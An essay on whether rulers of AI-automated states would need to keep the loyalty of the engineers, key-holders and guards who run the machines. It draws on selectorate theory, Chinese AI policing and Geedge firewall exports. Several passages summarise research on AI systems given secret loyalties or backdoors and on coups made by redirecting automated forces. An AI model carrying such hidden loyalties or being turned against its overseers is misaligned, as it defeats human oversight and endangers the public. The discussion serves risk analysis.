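# Whether automated regimes must win the loyalty of the engineers and security staff who run them

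## Why rulers depend on other people, and what automation might change

An automated regime is a government that relies mainly on machines to produce its wealth, run its offices and enforce its orders. No such government exists yet. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) who think one is possible have mostly asked what would happen to the public once a ruler no longer needed its work. Such a ruler might still need the operators, a much smaller group of engineers and security staff whose work or consent keeps the automated systems running. The question is whether the ruler would have to win their loyalty, and whether that would mean shaping what they believe, as rulers have long tried to do with the public.

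### What a dictator needs from other people

Even a dictator cannot grow the food, collect the taxes and guard the prisons by himself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how AI could gradually erode human influence, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) name labour, taxes and military service as the resources that states have historically drawn from their citizens. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that needing these resources pushed states to treat people better than they otherwise might have. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to the people who will serve in it. They say that investment in schooling under autocratic rule in South Korea and Taiwan helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

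Autocrats answer to their people less directly than elected governments do, but they still have to staff a police force, an army and an intelligence service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits autocrats in two ways. First, the security forces can overthrow the government, or stand aside while somebody else does, if it antagonises them too much or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Second, individual officers and whole units can refuse particular orders. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that present autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often refuse once the orders become cruel enough.

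Troops sometimes refuse to act against a crowd, so a ruler who uses them takes a real risk, though one he will usually survive. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019), an article on how modern dictators stay in power, cites a count of 46 episodes between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to an unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. In 17 percent of them, or about eight, the crackdown led members of the security forces to defect. Earlier, in the Philippines, a protest movement grew after troops shot the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983. It eventually split the army's support for President Ferdinand Marcos and brought him down.

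Whether a conscript fires when ordered to depends partly on whether he thinks the regime deserves obedience, whether he expects it to last another year, and whether he expects the men beside him to obey. Beliefs like these also affect the taxpayer who considers cheating and the official who considers leaking a file, so a ruler may spend money and effort on shaping them. He has other tools too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian practices, draws on a scheme by the political scientists Frantz and Kendall-Taylor that includes three tools: co-optation (buying support), repression, and legitimation (building a good public image).

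Belief management is a ruler's attempt to shape what people think about the regime, its strength and its right to rule, as distinct from paying or threatening them. It is somewhat broader than legitimation, since a ruler who cannot persuade people that his rule is rightful may still want them to think he is unbeatable.

### Spin and fear

Dictators have ruled in two broad styles. To rule by fear is to frighten people openly. To rule by spin is to convince them that the ruler is competent and means well, and to hide whatever violence he still uses. (Guriev and Treisman call the rulers who rely on spin "informational autocrats".)

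Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya through fear. He mocked rulers who killed their enemies in secret, and he boasted that his own opponents had been "executed on television". Guriev and Treisman use Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as an example of spin. Lee co-opted shareholders in the main media companies, and the companies' supposedly independent boards then did the censoring for him. He used lawsuits rather than the police against offending journalists. Newspaper readers could easily believe that Singapore had a free press.

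Threats and belief management overlap a little in Gaddafi's case. Killing an opponent is repression, but broadcasting the killing is also belief management, because it shows millions of people who never planned to rebel how strong the regime is.

Over the past few decades, dictators have increasingly ruled by spin rather than fear. Guriev and Treisman found that, among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62 percent of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. Their data end in 2015 and any count of such killings is rough, but the true decline may be larger, because better reporting should have made the recent rulers look worse. In speeches to the general public, words related to violence made up 1.41 percent of what rulers by fear said and 0.51 percent of what rulers by spin said. The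 rulers by spin also talked about the economy more than twice as often. Guriev and Treisman picked the speakers by hand (seven rulers by fear, from Stalin to Kim Jong Un, and five by spin), so the speech comparison is more an illustration of the distinction than proof of it.

Rulers have long aimed their persuasion at their own enforcers as well as the public. Guriev and Treisman argue that official ideologies such as Marxism were intended, at least in part, to motivate the state's agents to punish opponents violently. A policeman who believes that dissidents are evil will find it easier to beat them. The share of non-democracies with an official ideology fell from 42 percent in 1983 to about 20 percent in the 1990s and 2000s. They connect this with the decline in mass repression, since a ruler who orders less violence has less need to convince the people who carry it out. Automation might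 change what share of their persuasion rulers direct at enforcers.

### Whose support counts

Some people's support matters more to a ruler than others'. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out what political scientists call selectorate theory, which starts with two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and so could become one of the supporters he depends on. The winning coalition is the smallest set of supporters he needs to stay in power.

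The selectorate can be far larger than the winning coalition. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens, and the winning coalition is roughly a majority of the voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be all party members, and the winning coalition may be only the party's central committee.

A leader can reward supporters with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as cash, a villa, a monopoly on importing cars or permission to take bribes, go only to the people he chooses. Public goods, such as clean water and national defence, reach everyone, whether or not they support him. When the winning coalition is small, private goods are the cheaper way to keep it content because the leader has few people to pay. If the coalition numbered millions, each share would be tiny, so the leader would do better to spend the money on policies that benefit them all. Bueno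 de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect leaders to put more weight on effective public policy as the winning coalition grows. How much each supporter can ask for also depends on how easily the leader could replace him.

Leaders must also worry about people outside their coalition, who can revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extend the theory to cover this threat in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Some public goods, such as freedom of assembly and information, also help rebels organise. A leader threatened by revolution can therefore restrict these goods or try to appease the public by providing more, and his choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from.

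Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on outside income, such as oil money, and so depends less on its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the groups that matter most to it, including social elites and the military. An automated economy might put a government in the same position without any oil.

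### The claim in four premises

The argument that an automated regime must win over its operators runs as follows:

1. Automation removes the ruler's need for mass cooperation.
2. Some people must still run the machines.
3. Those people can withhold their work or turn the machines on the ruler.
4. The ruler must therefore manage their loyalty, partly by managing their beliefs.

The last item is inferred from the other three, but it can be false even if they are true, so it needs its own evidence.

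Nobody has yet seen automation on the scale that premise 1 requires, so the case for it is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems produce most of a country's output, the state can live on taxes from their profits and has much less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or productive. If AI systems also do much of the policing, the state may be able to predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. The closest real test is the Gulf monarchies, which have used oil income in place of citizens' taxes and foreign staff in place of much of their citizens' labour. The test is imperfect because the work went to other people, not machines.

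For premise 2, how many people a regime needs matters as much as whether it needs any. A regime that needs fifty thousand technicians has a different problem from one that needs twelve. Amodei says that his main fear about autonomous weapons and AI strategists is "having too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. If that happened, premise 2 would barely be true. The relevant evidence includes who repairs, supplies, updates and supervises automated systems, and the results from 2025 and 2026 on how much of the work of building and maintaining AI the systems can already do themselves.

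Premise 3 involves two separate powers, withholding work and turning the machines on the ruler. An engineer who withholds his work has leverage only if the machines fail before the ruler can replace him. Turning the machines on the ruler requires access to the commands, which most employees will never have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, raises the possibility that automated militaries would make coups more likely, since plotters could take over the controlling AI through political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions that insiders slip in, or cyberattack. The paper's list of methods comes with no estimate of how often anyone would use them. The 46 crackdowns are a reason for caution, because they show that people who could defect mostly do not. Research on coups also bears on premise 3, as does the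 record of scientists in the Soviet Union and China, some of whom dissented while their governments badly needed them. Emigration is relevant too, because it is the most complete way of withholding one's work.

Premise 4 looks the most open to doubt. A ruler might keep his operators in line with high salaries, close surveillance and rival teams that check one another, whatever they thought of him. But these methods might not be enough. A rival can promise higher salaries, and threats work only if someone is prepared to carry them out. In an automated regime, that would be another operator, or a machine that another operator maintains. Belief management could help by convincing engineers that the regime will last, or that it deserves to, so that they discount the rival's promise. However, operators may be hard to persuade, because they probably belong to what Guriev and Treisman call the "informed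 elite", people who can see a ruler's failures despite his propaganda.

Selectorate theory bears on this premise because it offers a way to work out how much a ruler must spend to buy loyalty outright. Soviet and Chinese rulers paid their scientists and also tried to persuade them. The Gulf monarchies are a possible counterexample. If they have kept foreign engineers and guards reliable through pay and residence rules, with little effort to convert them, then rulers may not need their staff to believe in the regime.

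### Two stronger claims that do not follow

The public could still matter under these premises, because a ruler who can do without its cooperation can still fear it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, predicts a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens as human labour loses its value. The operators also have parents, friends and home towns. Kulveit and colleagues describe a limit on how much harm a government can do to the population its security forces come from, and that limit would survive in a weaker form for as long as the government recruited any operators at home. Persuading the public may also become so easy that no ruler would bother to stop. Amodei worries that a personal AI agent which gets to know someone over years could shape all of that person's opinions. If so, rulers might try to persuade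 the operators as well as the public.

The other overreach is to claim that no human except the ruler would matter, which leaves open who designs his robots and who checks that the design has worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes close to this claim. It argues that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but that AI that obeys the dictator's commands could take over these functions, and he could build a police force and army of drones and robots "designed to follow orders with total loyalty". If no one except the ruler mattered, premise 2 would be false and there would be no operators to win over.

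*Algorithmic A-Legality* rejects this picture altogether. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because AI systems have no experience or emotion and so cannot be motivated or punished as people can. It also argues that authoritarian governments will find their systems developing in ways they can neither predict nor sanction. The first argument is weaker than it seems, because a ruler only needs a drone to follow his orders every time, and a machine can do that without feeling anything. The argument about unpredictability is more serious. If the systems do behave unexpectedly, the ruler will still need operators who understand them well enough to notice and step in.

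## Who becomes indispensable when production and enforcement are automated

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, argued in a 2016 post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva that automated repression could free a leader from having to pay his supporters. She asked what an authoritarian government might do with such weapons at home, while most people who wrote about them were interested in their use in war.

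Roff began from selectorate theory, in which a leader survives by rewarding his winning coalition. A leader who rules by violence has to keep the people who carry it out happy, because they could turn on him. Autonomous weapons don't have to be rewarded with money or status. If they could recognise faces and track people's movements and online activity, they could find the leader's opponents as well as attack them. He could then keep the support of his own coalition through fear instead of rewards. Roff expected governments that could not build these weapons to buy them, on the black market if necessary.

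She considered the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return. She answered that every earlier system of terror had relied on humans, who are corruptible and fickle, so the past may be a poor guide to a system that does not rely on them. She also acknowledged that people might rise up anyway, and that much would depend on the leader's technology and whether he had outside income.

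The argument covers the people whom automated weapons would replace, but it omits the technicians who maintain those weapons and might demand higher pay. A government that buys its weapons because it cannot build them will probably also need the seller's help to maintain them.

A commenter on the post suggested a version that needs much less technology, in which people still supervise riot-control robots remotely. The regime would need fewer of these operators than it now needs police, and could use people less willing to risk their lives. Digital records would show what each operator did, and a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators working in a few buildings. The commenter added that robots could rely more on nonlethal force, which would give protesters fewer martyrs.

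This is more plausible than Roff's version because it keeps some humans and addresses who watches them. It deals well with operators who refuse to work, since guards can see who is absent. But an operator who carries no weapon still controls armed robots. If he turned them on the guards, the digital record would show what he had done, perhaps too late to help. The loyalists are also a problem because guards strong enough to protect a ruler are strong enough to overthrow him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

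### What replacing people does to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, takes Roff's idea much further. It argues that AI more capable than human experts could replace all the soldiers, officials and workers whom a dictator now needs. These replacements could have a singular loyalty, obeying one person or office rather than the law or an institution. One person might then carry out a coup with no human support. Afterwards he could defeat a strike by having machines do the strikers' work, and he could replace even any allies who had helped him.

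Kulveit and colleagues see a similar attraction for governments already in power. AI systems that a government really controlled would not build up their own power bases, take bribes or defy an order on principle, as human officials can. Automated armies would also remove one reason governments have had to extend political rights. Reviewing why democracies arose, von Knebel (2026) points out in *Tearing at the Seams?* that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.

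Forethought also warns that a ruler's own AI system could have a secret loyalty to someone else while appearing to serve his government. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, but a senior employee, an official or a foreign adversary could also be responsible. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore shifts part of the threat to the ruler from the army to the people who develop the AI.

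In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, partly because it took so much technical work. It expected this to get easier once AI systems did most AI development, since an executive could then have them insert the loyalty without telling anybody. A ruler who cuts his development staff has fewer people to keep happy, but also fewer who might notice that one of them has tampered with the system.

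Forethought's argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought made it, and Forethought does not expect full automation to happen overnight. Until full automation arrives, a ruler has to use systems that still need people.

### How many people these systems need now

Some of the best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial-recognition AI in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from AI companies. One contract called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

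A simple comparison would be misleading because police buy more AI where there has been trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting, and the police cannot control the weather. So the researchers asked whether such weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

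unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (weather) + c × (weather × AI stock)

They also adjusted for lasting differences between places and for changes over time. A negative c means that AI weakens the effect of the weather. They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23, measuring everything in standard deviations (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies). An increase of one standard deviation in AI therefore cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where the police had built up both AI and surveillance cameras, the effect fell by about half.

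The estimate of c is fairly uncertain, and in the simplest version it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Police forces also did not buy AI at random. However, the AI that public bodies such as hospitals and schools bought had no clear effect on unrest, so better-run local government probably does not explain the whole result.

Police forces also hired significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrol. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI can do some of a patrol officer's work, but that someone still has to analyse what it finds. A desk officer can disobey by not passing on a name, which is less visible than refusing an order in front of a crowd, as a patrol officer may have to do. The finding covers only new recruits, not the size of the whole force, and it leaves out the engineers at the 1,095 companies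 with security contracts, so some of the work may have moved to them.

Files leaked in 2025 from Geedge Networks give a closer view of those engineers. The Chinese company sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, and the files include its internal notes, support tickets and source code. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) uses them to work out how the system operates in Myanmar, where the military seized power in 2021. The activist group found Geedge equipment in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecommunications companies. Staff at a government cyber-security centre control it from two command centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw. The system can block apps and locate mobile phone users in real time, in a country with 33.4 million internet users.

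The agreement included monthly updates, express delivery of spare parts and visits by Geedge technicians. After a three-year warranty ends, the plan is for the ministry to buy a support package that puts two Geedge engineers in Myanmar.

Two engineers is a small number, but most of the people involved work for other organisations, including the telecommunications companies, which have their own technicians. In April 2024, Mytel, a mobile operator partly owned by Myanmar's military, had network disruptions connected with the system. Its technicians tried and failed to fix the problem, and staff from the cyber-security centre had to meet them at Mytel to deal with it.

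Geedge's staff in China also have to keep up with people who evade the system. According to Lantern, a collection of findings from research on censorship, the staff reverse-engineered popular VPNs (tools that hide what a person does online) to learn how to block them. They had listed nine as "resolved". If they stopped, the machines in Myanmar would keep running but would probably block less and less.

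### Who can stop the system, and who can redirect it

Operators can stop a system by withholding work, sabotaging it, or letting it break down, which is like a strike. They can also redirect it to act for someone else, which is like a coup. The most serious way to redirect it is to turn the machines on the ruler.

Whether a strike would work depends on how long the system can run without the strikers (r days) and how long the ruler needs to replace them (q days). If q is larger than r, he loses the system for q − r days. Otherwise, the strike achieves nothing. If developers walked out of a system that could run for ninety days without them, and their replacements needed sixty days to learn it, the ruler would lose no time. If power workers cut the electricity and army engineers needed two days to restore it, he would lose two days, which could be enough to bring him down if a crowd were already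 outside the palace.

Nobody has measured these times for an automated regime, so the entries below are rough judgements based on how data centres and surveillance systems work today.

| Role | How long the system runs without them | How fast the ruler can replace them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Months, though it gets worse as opponents adapt | Slowly, unless another company sells a similar system | Redirect it with hidden instructions; stop it only slowly |
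| Holders of access keys | Until a key expires or a major change needs approval | In minutes if someone else has a spare key; otherwise perhaps only by rebuilding the system | Redirect it or stop it at once |
| Data-centre and power staff | Seconds to days | Days to weeks | Stop it, usually at one site |
| Hardware suppliers | Months or years, until parts fail | Slowly, if few companies make the parts | Stop it slowly; redirect it only if they have tampered with the equipment |
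| Enforcement supervisors | No time at all if a human must approve each action; otherwise much longer | Weeks to months | Redirect the machines they control, or ignore targets |
| Armed guards | Until somebody attacks | Hours or days, if the ruler has other loyal troops | Stop it by force; redirect it only with help from someone who has access |

Developers who want to redirect a system have to plant hidden instructions in advance, and these have to survive testing. People who hold access keys, the passwords and codes that prove an order is genuine, can just give the order. There may be only two or three of them, which makes them easy to watch but very dangerous to offend. A ruler could keep the keys himself or split access among rival teams. If he kept them, he would still have to trust whoever set them up, and he could hardly approve every routine change in person.

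Data-centre workers can usually only switch things off. In Myanmar, the crew at one of the 26 sites could disable just a small part of the national system, and doing so might not disconnect anyone. Geedge's equipment includes a device that taps the fibre-optic cable and protects the connected equipment from failures. Such devices commonly let traffic through when the inspection machines go down, so a walkout might give people uncensored internet access for a while.

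Guards have considerable power to stop a system but very little to redirect it on their own. They can smash the servers or lock everyone out, but most would not know how to give a drone a new target. They can, however, force someone else to do it. They also control who gets into the building, which matters if orders have to come from inside. Justice For Myanmar, for example, thinks the network used to manage the Geedge equipment is probably completely isolated from the internet.

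Engineers and guards are most dangerous to the regime when they act together. An engineer with the right keys can give an order alone, but a guard in the room can drag him away from the keyboard. If the guard is on his side, there may be nobody else close enough to stop him. The arrangement depends on the armed loyalists staying loyal, which the reader who answered Roff assumed.

Plotters also need to redirect only part of an automated force. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It expects that someone who hacked an automated army could likewise disable some systems and take over others. Redirecting a tenth of a drone force and stopping the rest might be enough.

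Many people may have smaller powers to redirect a system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared six systems in use, from American licence-plate readers to a Chinese policing platform, and found that developers, administrators and users all made choices that affected how far the systems enabled authoritarian practices. A user who searches for the wrong person redirects the system slightly, but could not use that power to overthrow a ruler.

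### Whether foreign suppliers hold the veto

The people with the most power to stop such a system may live abroad. If Geedge withheld its updates and spare parts, Myanmar might have nobody of its own who could keep the system running. Geedge also has close links to the Chinese state, so a ruler in this position might reasonably worry more about staying on good terms with Beijing than about what his own technicians believe.

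Suppliers do sometimes leave, but Pakistan kept its national firewall after losing one because there was another seller. Sandvine, which had worked on the firewall, left the country in 2023 under American sanctions, and Lantern records that Geedge took over. Lantern also summarises a study of the leak by the research group InterSecLab, which found that a government can now buy a national firewall instead of spending years developing one.

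The departure of foreign owners has not stopped Myanmar's system either. In 2021 the Norwegian company Telenor announced the sale of its mobile network there. The buyer was a joint venture that included a conglomerate with military links, and the network now has Geedge equipment in Yangon and Mandalay.

Some suppliers may never have had the power to stop the surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) includes a response from Thales, a French technology group that journalists had linked to Geedge. Thales said that Geedge's software did not need the Thales product to function. Thales had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, withdrawing the product would not have shut down the surveillance.

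A foreign supplier can stop a system by withdrawing, but the effect is usually slow, and may take months with a supplier in China, for example, because the installed machines keep running while the ruler looks for another seller. He might worry more that the supplier could use a monthly update to change what the machines do. His own staff also remain a threat, since a power crew in Yangon can cut the electricity immediately.

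A large country can avoid relying on any one supplier. Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (2026) reports that Geedge is only one of the companies behind China's own system. Researchers had identified three kinds of DNS injector in that system, devices that give false answers when a computer looks up a banned website, and only one behaved like Geedge's code. A ruler who builds his systems at home, as China does, can escape much of the veto that foreign suppliers would hold, but he has to find the developers and keep them loyal himself.

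## What the loyalty of a small group costs

Selectorate theory helps work out what a ruler would have to pay his engineers and guards to keep them from defecting to a rival. In an automated regime, the selectorate (S) would mostly be people who can run or guard the machines, and the winning coalition (W) would be as many of them as the ruler needs.

### How a leader and a rival bid for support

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model politics as a contest between a leader and a challenger, repeated indefinitely. Each round has four steps:

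1. The leader picks his coalition and spends some of his revenue (R) on public goods for everyone and private goods for the coalition. He keeps the rest.
2. The challenger names a coalition of his own and makes a competing offer.
3. All members of the selectorate choose between the two at the same moment. The leader falls only if fewer than W of his supporters stay with him and at least W people back the challenger.
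4. The winner pays what he offered. If the leader has survived, he faces a new challenger in the next round.

They use a simple example to show what the leader will offer. Suppose he has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would give each person in the country a benefit worth $20. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, which they would prefer. If he needs 100, he can give them only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. By this logic, a regime that depended on a dozen technicians would reward them with cash or privileges.

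The leader can usually keep his supporters without spending all his revenue, because the challenger cannot promise them a lasting place in his coalition. The challenger's best offer is to spend everything on a new coalition that includes the current supporter who likes the leader least. That supporter would receive a large payment at once but might later be dropped. Members of the selectorate feel more affinity for some leaders than for others, perhaps because of friendship or shared ideology, and they discover their affinity for the challenger only after he has taken power. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people who like him most, since they are the hardest for the next challenger to tempt away.

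A defector may therefore put the challenger in power and still lose his place. He does not know whether he will be among the W people the new leader picks from S, so he puts his chance at W/S. The challenger may promise to keep him, but nothing would force the challenger to keep that promise. The current leader has already picked supporters who like him, and they can expect him to keep paying them. The smaller W/S is, the more a supporter risks by defecting and the less the leader has to pay him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm.

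### The price of a hundred supporters

A simplified version of the model, with only private goods and no personal affinity, shows how much the leader saves. Each supporter receives g per year. The discount factor, d, is the value to him today of a dollar promised for next year, so if d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

A supporter who stays expects g every year, which is worth g/(1 − d) in total. If he defects, he gets an equal share of the challenger's whole revenue once, and then a W/S chance of g in each later year. He stays if:

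g/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × dg/(1 − d)

The leader pays just enough to make the two sides equal. Solving for g and multiplying by W gives the total bill:

total pay = R / [1 + (d/(1 − d)) × (1 − W/S)]

The table applies this to a ruler who needs 100 supporters and has revenue of $1 billion a year, with d at 0.9. The figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real government.

| Qualified people (S) | A defector's chance of being kept on (W/S) | Total pay as a share of revenue | Pay per supporter |
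|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | $1.0 million |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11% | $1.1 million |
| 200 | 50% | 18% | $1.8 million |
| 120 | 83% | 40% | $4.0 million |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | $10.0 million |

Even a small group can be expensive to keep loyal if few people have its skills. The ruler needs the same number of people in every row, but he pays four times as much when only 120 people can do the work as when 10,000 can. With 120, a rival would have to rehire nearly all of them, so a defector could be fairly confident of keeping his job.

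Training replacements therefore lowers the cost of loyalty. A ruler with 120 qualified people could train 80 more and save about $218 million a year, even if he never hired any of them. Further training saves much less. Increasing the number of qualified people from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only about one percent of revenue.

This would lower the existing engineers' pay. In the full model too, a larger selectorate leaves the leader's supporters worse off, as long as he needs the support of no more than about half of it. The engineers would therefore have a reason to teach slowly or keep poor records of how the system works, and the ruler may have nobody else to teach the newcomers.

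### How many people a rival must win over

The 40 percent figure applies only if the ruler must keep all 100 people. Under the rules that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use, he would not have to. A challenger who needs 100 of the 120 fails if the leader keeps just 21, because only 99 are left. By the same simplified arithmetic, those 21 would cost about 2.5 percent of revenue. This could work for a leader who needs votes, since he stays in office as long as nobody can replace him, but not for a ruler who needs 100 people to run the system.

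A rival might also be able to bring the ruler down without a team of his own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a rule under which the leader falls as soon as he has fewer than W supporters, regardless of who backs the challenger. The leader then has a reason to keep more than W supporters, because a rival has to lure away all the extra supporters and one more.

Keeping spares can greatly reduce what the ruler must pay for loyalty. Without them, a rival could offer one supporter everything he would control if he won. In the simplified model, matching that offer for each of his 100 supporters would cost the ruler about ten times his revenue, even if the country had 10,000 qualified people. If he kept 100 spares on the payroll, the total cost would fall to about 20 percent of revenue. If only 120 people were qualified, he could not afford enough protection however many of them he hired.

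Paying for loyalty may be cheap when a rival has to take over the machines and run them, but hopeless when he only has to break them and one person can do it. In the second case, a ruler would do better to change the machines so that no single person could break them.

### Where beliefs enter the price

The price of supporters also depends on what they expect. If d fell from 0.9 to 0.5, keeping 100 supporters out of 10,000 would cost the ruler half his revenue instead of a tenth. An engineer might discount the future that heavily if he thought the money would run out in a year or two, whoever was in charge. A ruler who could convince him otherwise would save a great deal. The ruler could also save money by convincing the engineer that the rival would sack everyone, because the price depends on how likely the engineer thinks he is to keep his job under the rival.

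Belief plays a more direct role in the full model, because affinity can come from shared ideology. If affinities are strong enough, the leader can keep his coalition without paying it, but only if he needs no more than about half of the selectorate and so can choose people who already favour him.

A ruler who needs 100 of the 120 available specialists has to take many who do not favor him. If their affinities for him are spread evenly around zero, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, at least 40 of his 100 would prefer an average challenger. He would have to pay them or change their minds. A shortage of specialists therefore makes changing minds more useful to him, but also harder, since he cannot simply hire people who already agree with him.

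### How a leader learns whom to trust

In the original model, a new leader learns at once which supporters suit him. In *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), he learns this slowly. Supporters try to seem likeable, and because the leader still relies on people he may later drop, he tells all of them that he trusts them until the moment he drops them.

Suppose that a share a₀ of the coalition suits the leader at the start, and that he has a chance q each year of recognising any given supporter who does not. He replaces the ones he recognises. After t years, the suitable share is:

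aₜ = a₀ / [a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − q)ᵗ]

The chance that he drops a given supporter that year is q(1 − aₜ). If half the coalition suits him at first and q is 0.2, this chance falls from 10 percent in the first year to about 2 percent after ten years.

Early on, supporters fear their own leader as well as any rival, so he has to pay them more. After Fidel Castro's revolution, two of his 21 original cabinet ministers were out by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960. Kim Jong Un removed his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power, about a year after consolidating his hold on North Korea. As the surviving supporters grow safer, they expect to be rewarded for longer and become more willing to put down a revolt. The leader can then give both them and the public less.

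In this model, if people who are purged go to a labour camp, a place in a new leader's coalition is worth less, so he has to offer its members more. Once the purges are over, the same threat adds little to what he has to offer.

A shortage of specialists would interrupt this process. A ruler who needs 100 of the 120 available can replace at most 20, so he may have to keep engineers he distrusts. They would have less to fear from him, which should make them cheaper to keep, but a rival could not easily replace them either.

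Melnick and colleagues tested their predictions on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Their data were mostly ratings by country experts. They used public-sector corruption as a proxy for private goods and equal access to public services as a proxy for public goods. They compared each country with itself over time, adjusting for the size of the winning coalition, national income, population, growth and natural resources.

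Total rewards fell as leaders stayed in office longer, and private goods made up a growing share of them. The effects were small. Between a leader's first and tenth year, total rewards fell by about 0.13 standard deviations and freedom of assembly by about 0.20. Moving from a fairly small winning coalition to a fairly large one raised total rewards by about one standard deviation.

When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with himself, the findings on freedom of assembly and torture held up, but the other policy results lost statistical significance. Their results for government spending on health, education and defence were in the expected direction but were not significant either. The average leader lasts only about four years, which leaves few years to compare.

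Gilli and Li (2021) propose another possible reason why policy gets worse, based on what members of the selectorate know about the kind of dictator they have. The tests by Melnick and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they measured what governments provided and not whether leaders had learned whom to trust.

### The dispute over the evidence

The main statistical criticism of selectorate theory concerns the tests in *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by the four political scientists who developed the original model. The book tries to show that the size of the winning coalition matters even after adjusting for how democratic a country is. This is difficult because democracies have large coalitions, so the two measures rise and fall together.

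*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) adjusted only for the part of a country's democracy score that its measures of winning coalition size (W) and selectorate size (S) could not explain. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes to coalition size any effect it shares with democracy, so the estimated effect of coalition size is the same as if democracy had been left out of the calculation.

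Correcting the mistake changed many results. In the book's test of government spending, the coefficient on coalition size went from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions were associated with less spending rather than more. Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. Clarke and Stone also found that the book's estimate of the extra life expectancy under the largest coalitions, nearly 13.5 years, was more than four times too high.

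Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty method, adjusting for the parts of democracy that coalition size does not cover. Coalition size had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

Much of the claim about coalition size therefore still holds, provided that the measure of coalition size is sound. The original measure was crude, with only five possible values for W and three for S. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better one, based on the V-Dem project's expert ratings of political institutions. Melnick and colleagues used this newer measure in their tests.

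The evidence for the loyalty norm is weaker. Clarke and Stone report that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, which makes them practically the same variable. Those data could not show whether a leader pays his supporters less when he has more people to choose from, and the argument about scarce skills depends on this claim. The 40 percent figure therefore rests on the logic of the model and has little statistical support.

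Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, object to selectorate theory's assumption that all members of the selectorate want the same things, so that only the size of a coalition matters, not who is in it. They argue that on this theory every country with a small winning coalition should look like North Korea. South Korea and Taiwan had small ruling coalitions in the early decades of their rapid growth, but invested heavily in education and infrastructure.

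China is another of their examples. Deng Xiaoping and his allies changed who belonged to the group that chose the country's leaders, without greatly enlarging it, by bringing in more provincial officials who gained from market reform. The government also looked after people who had no say in choosing leaders. Between 1997 and 2001, state companies laid off more than 30 million workers. The authorities often gave protesters their back pay while sending labour activists to prison.

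According to Gallagher and Hanson, even the later version of the theory, which allows for revolution, treats schools and free speech as a single package of public goods, so it cannot describe a leader who provides one and withholds the other. Melnick and colleagues measure political freedoms separately from public services, but their formal model still combines them.

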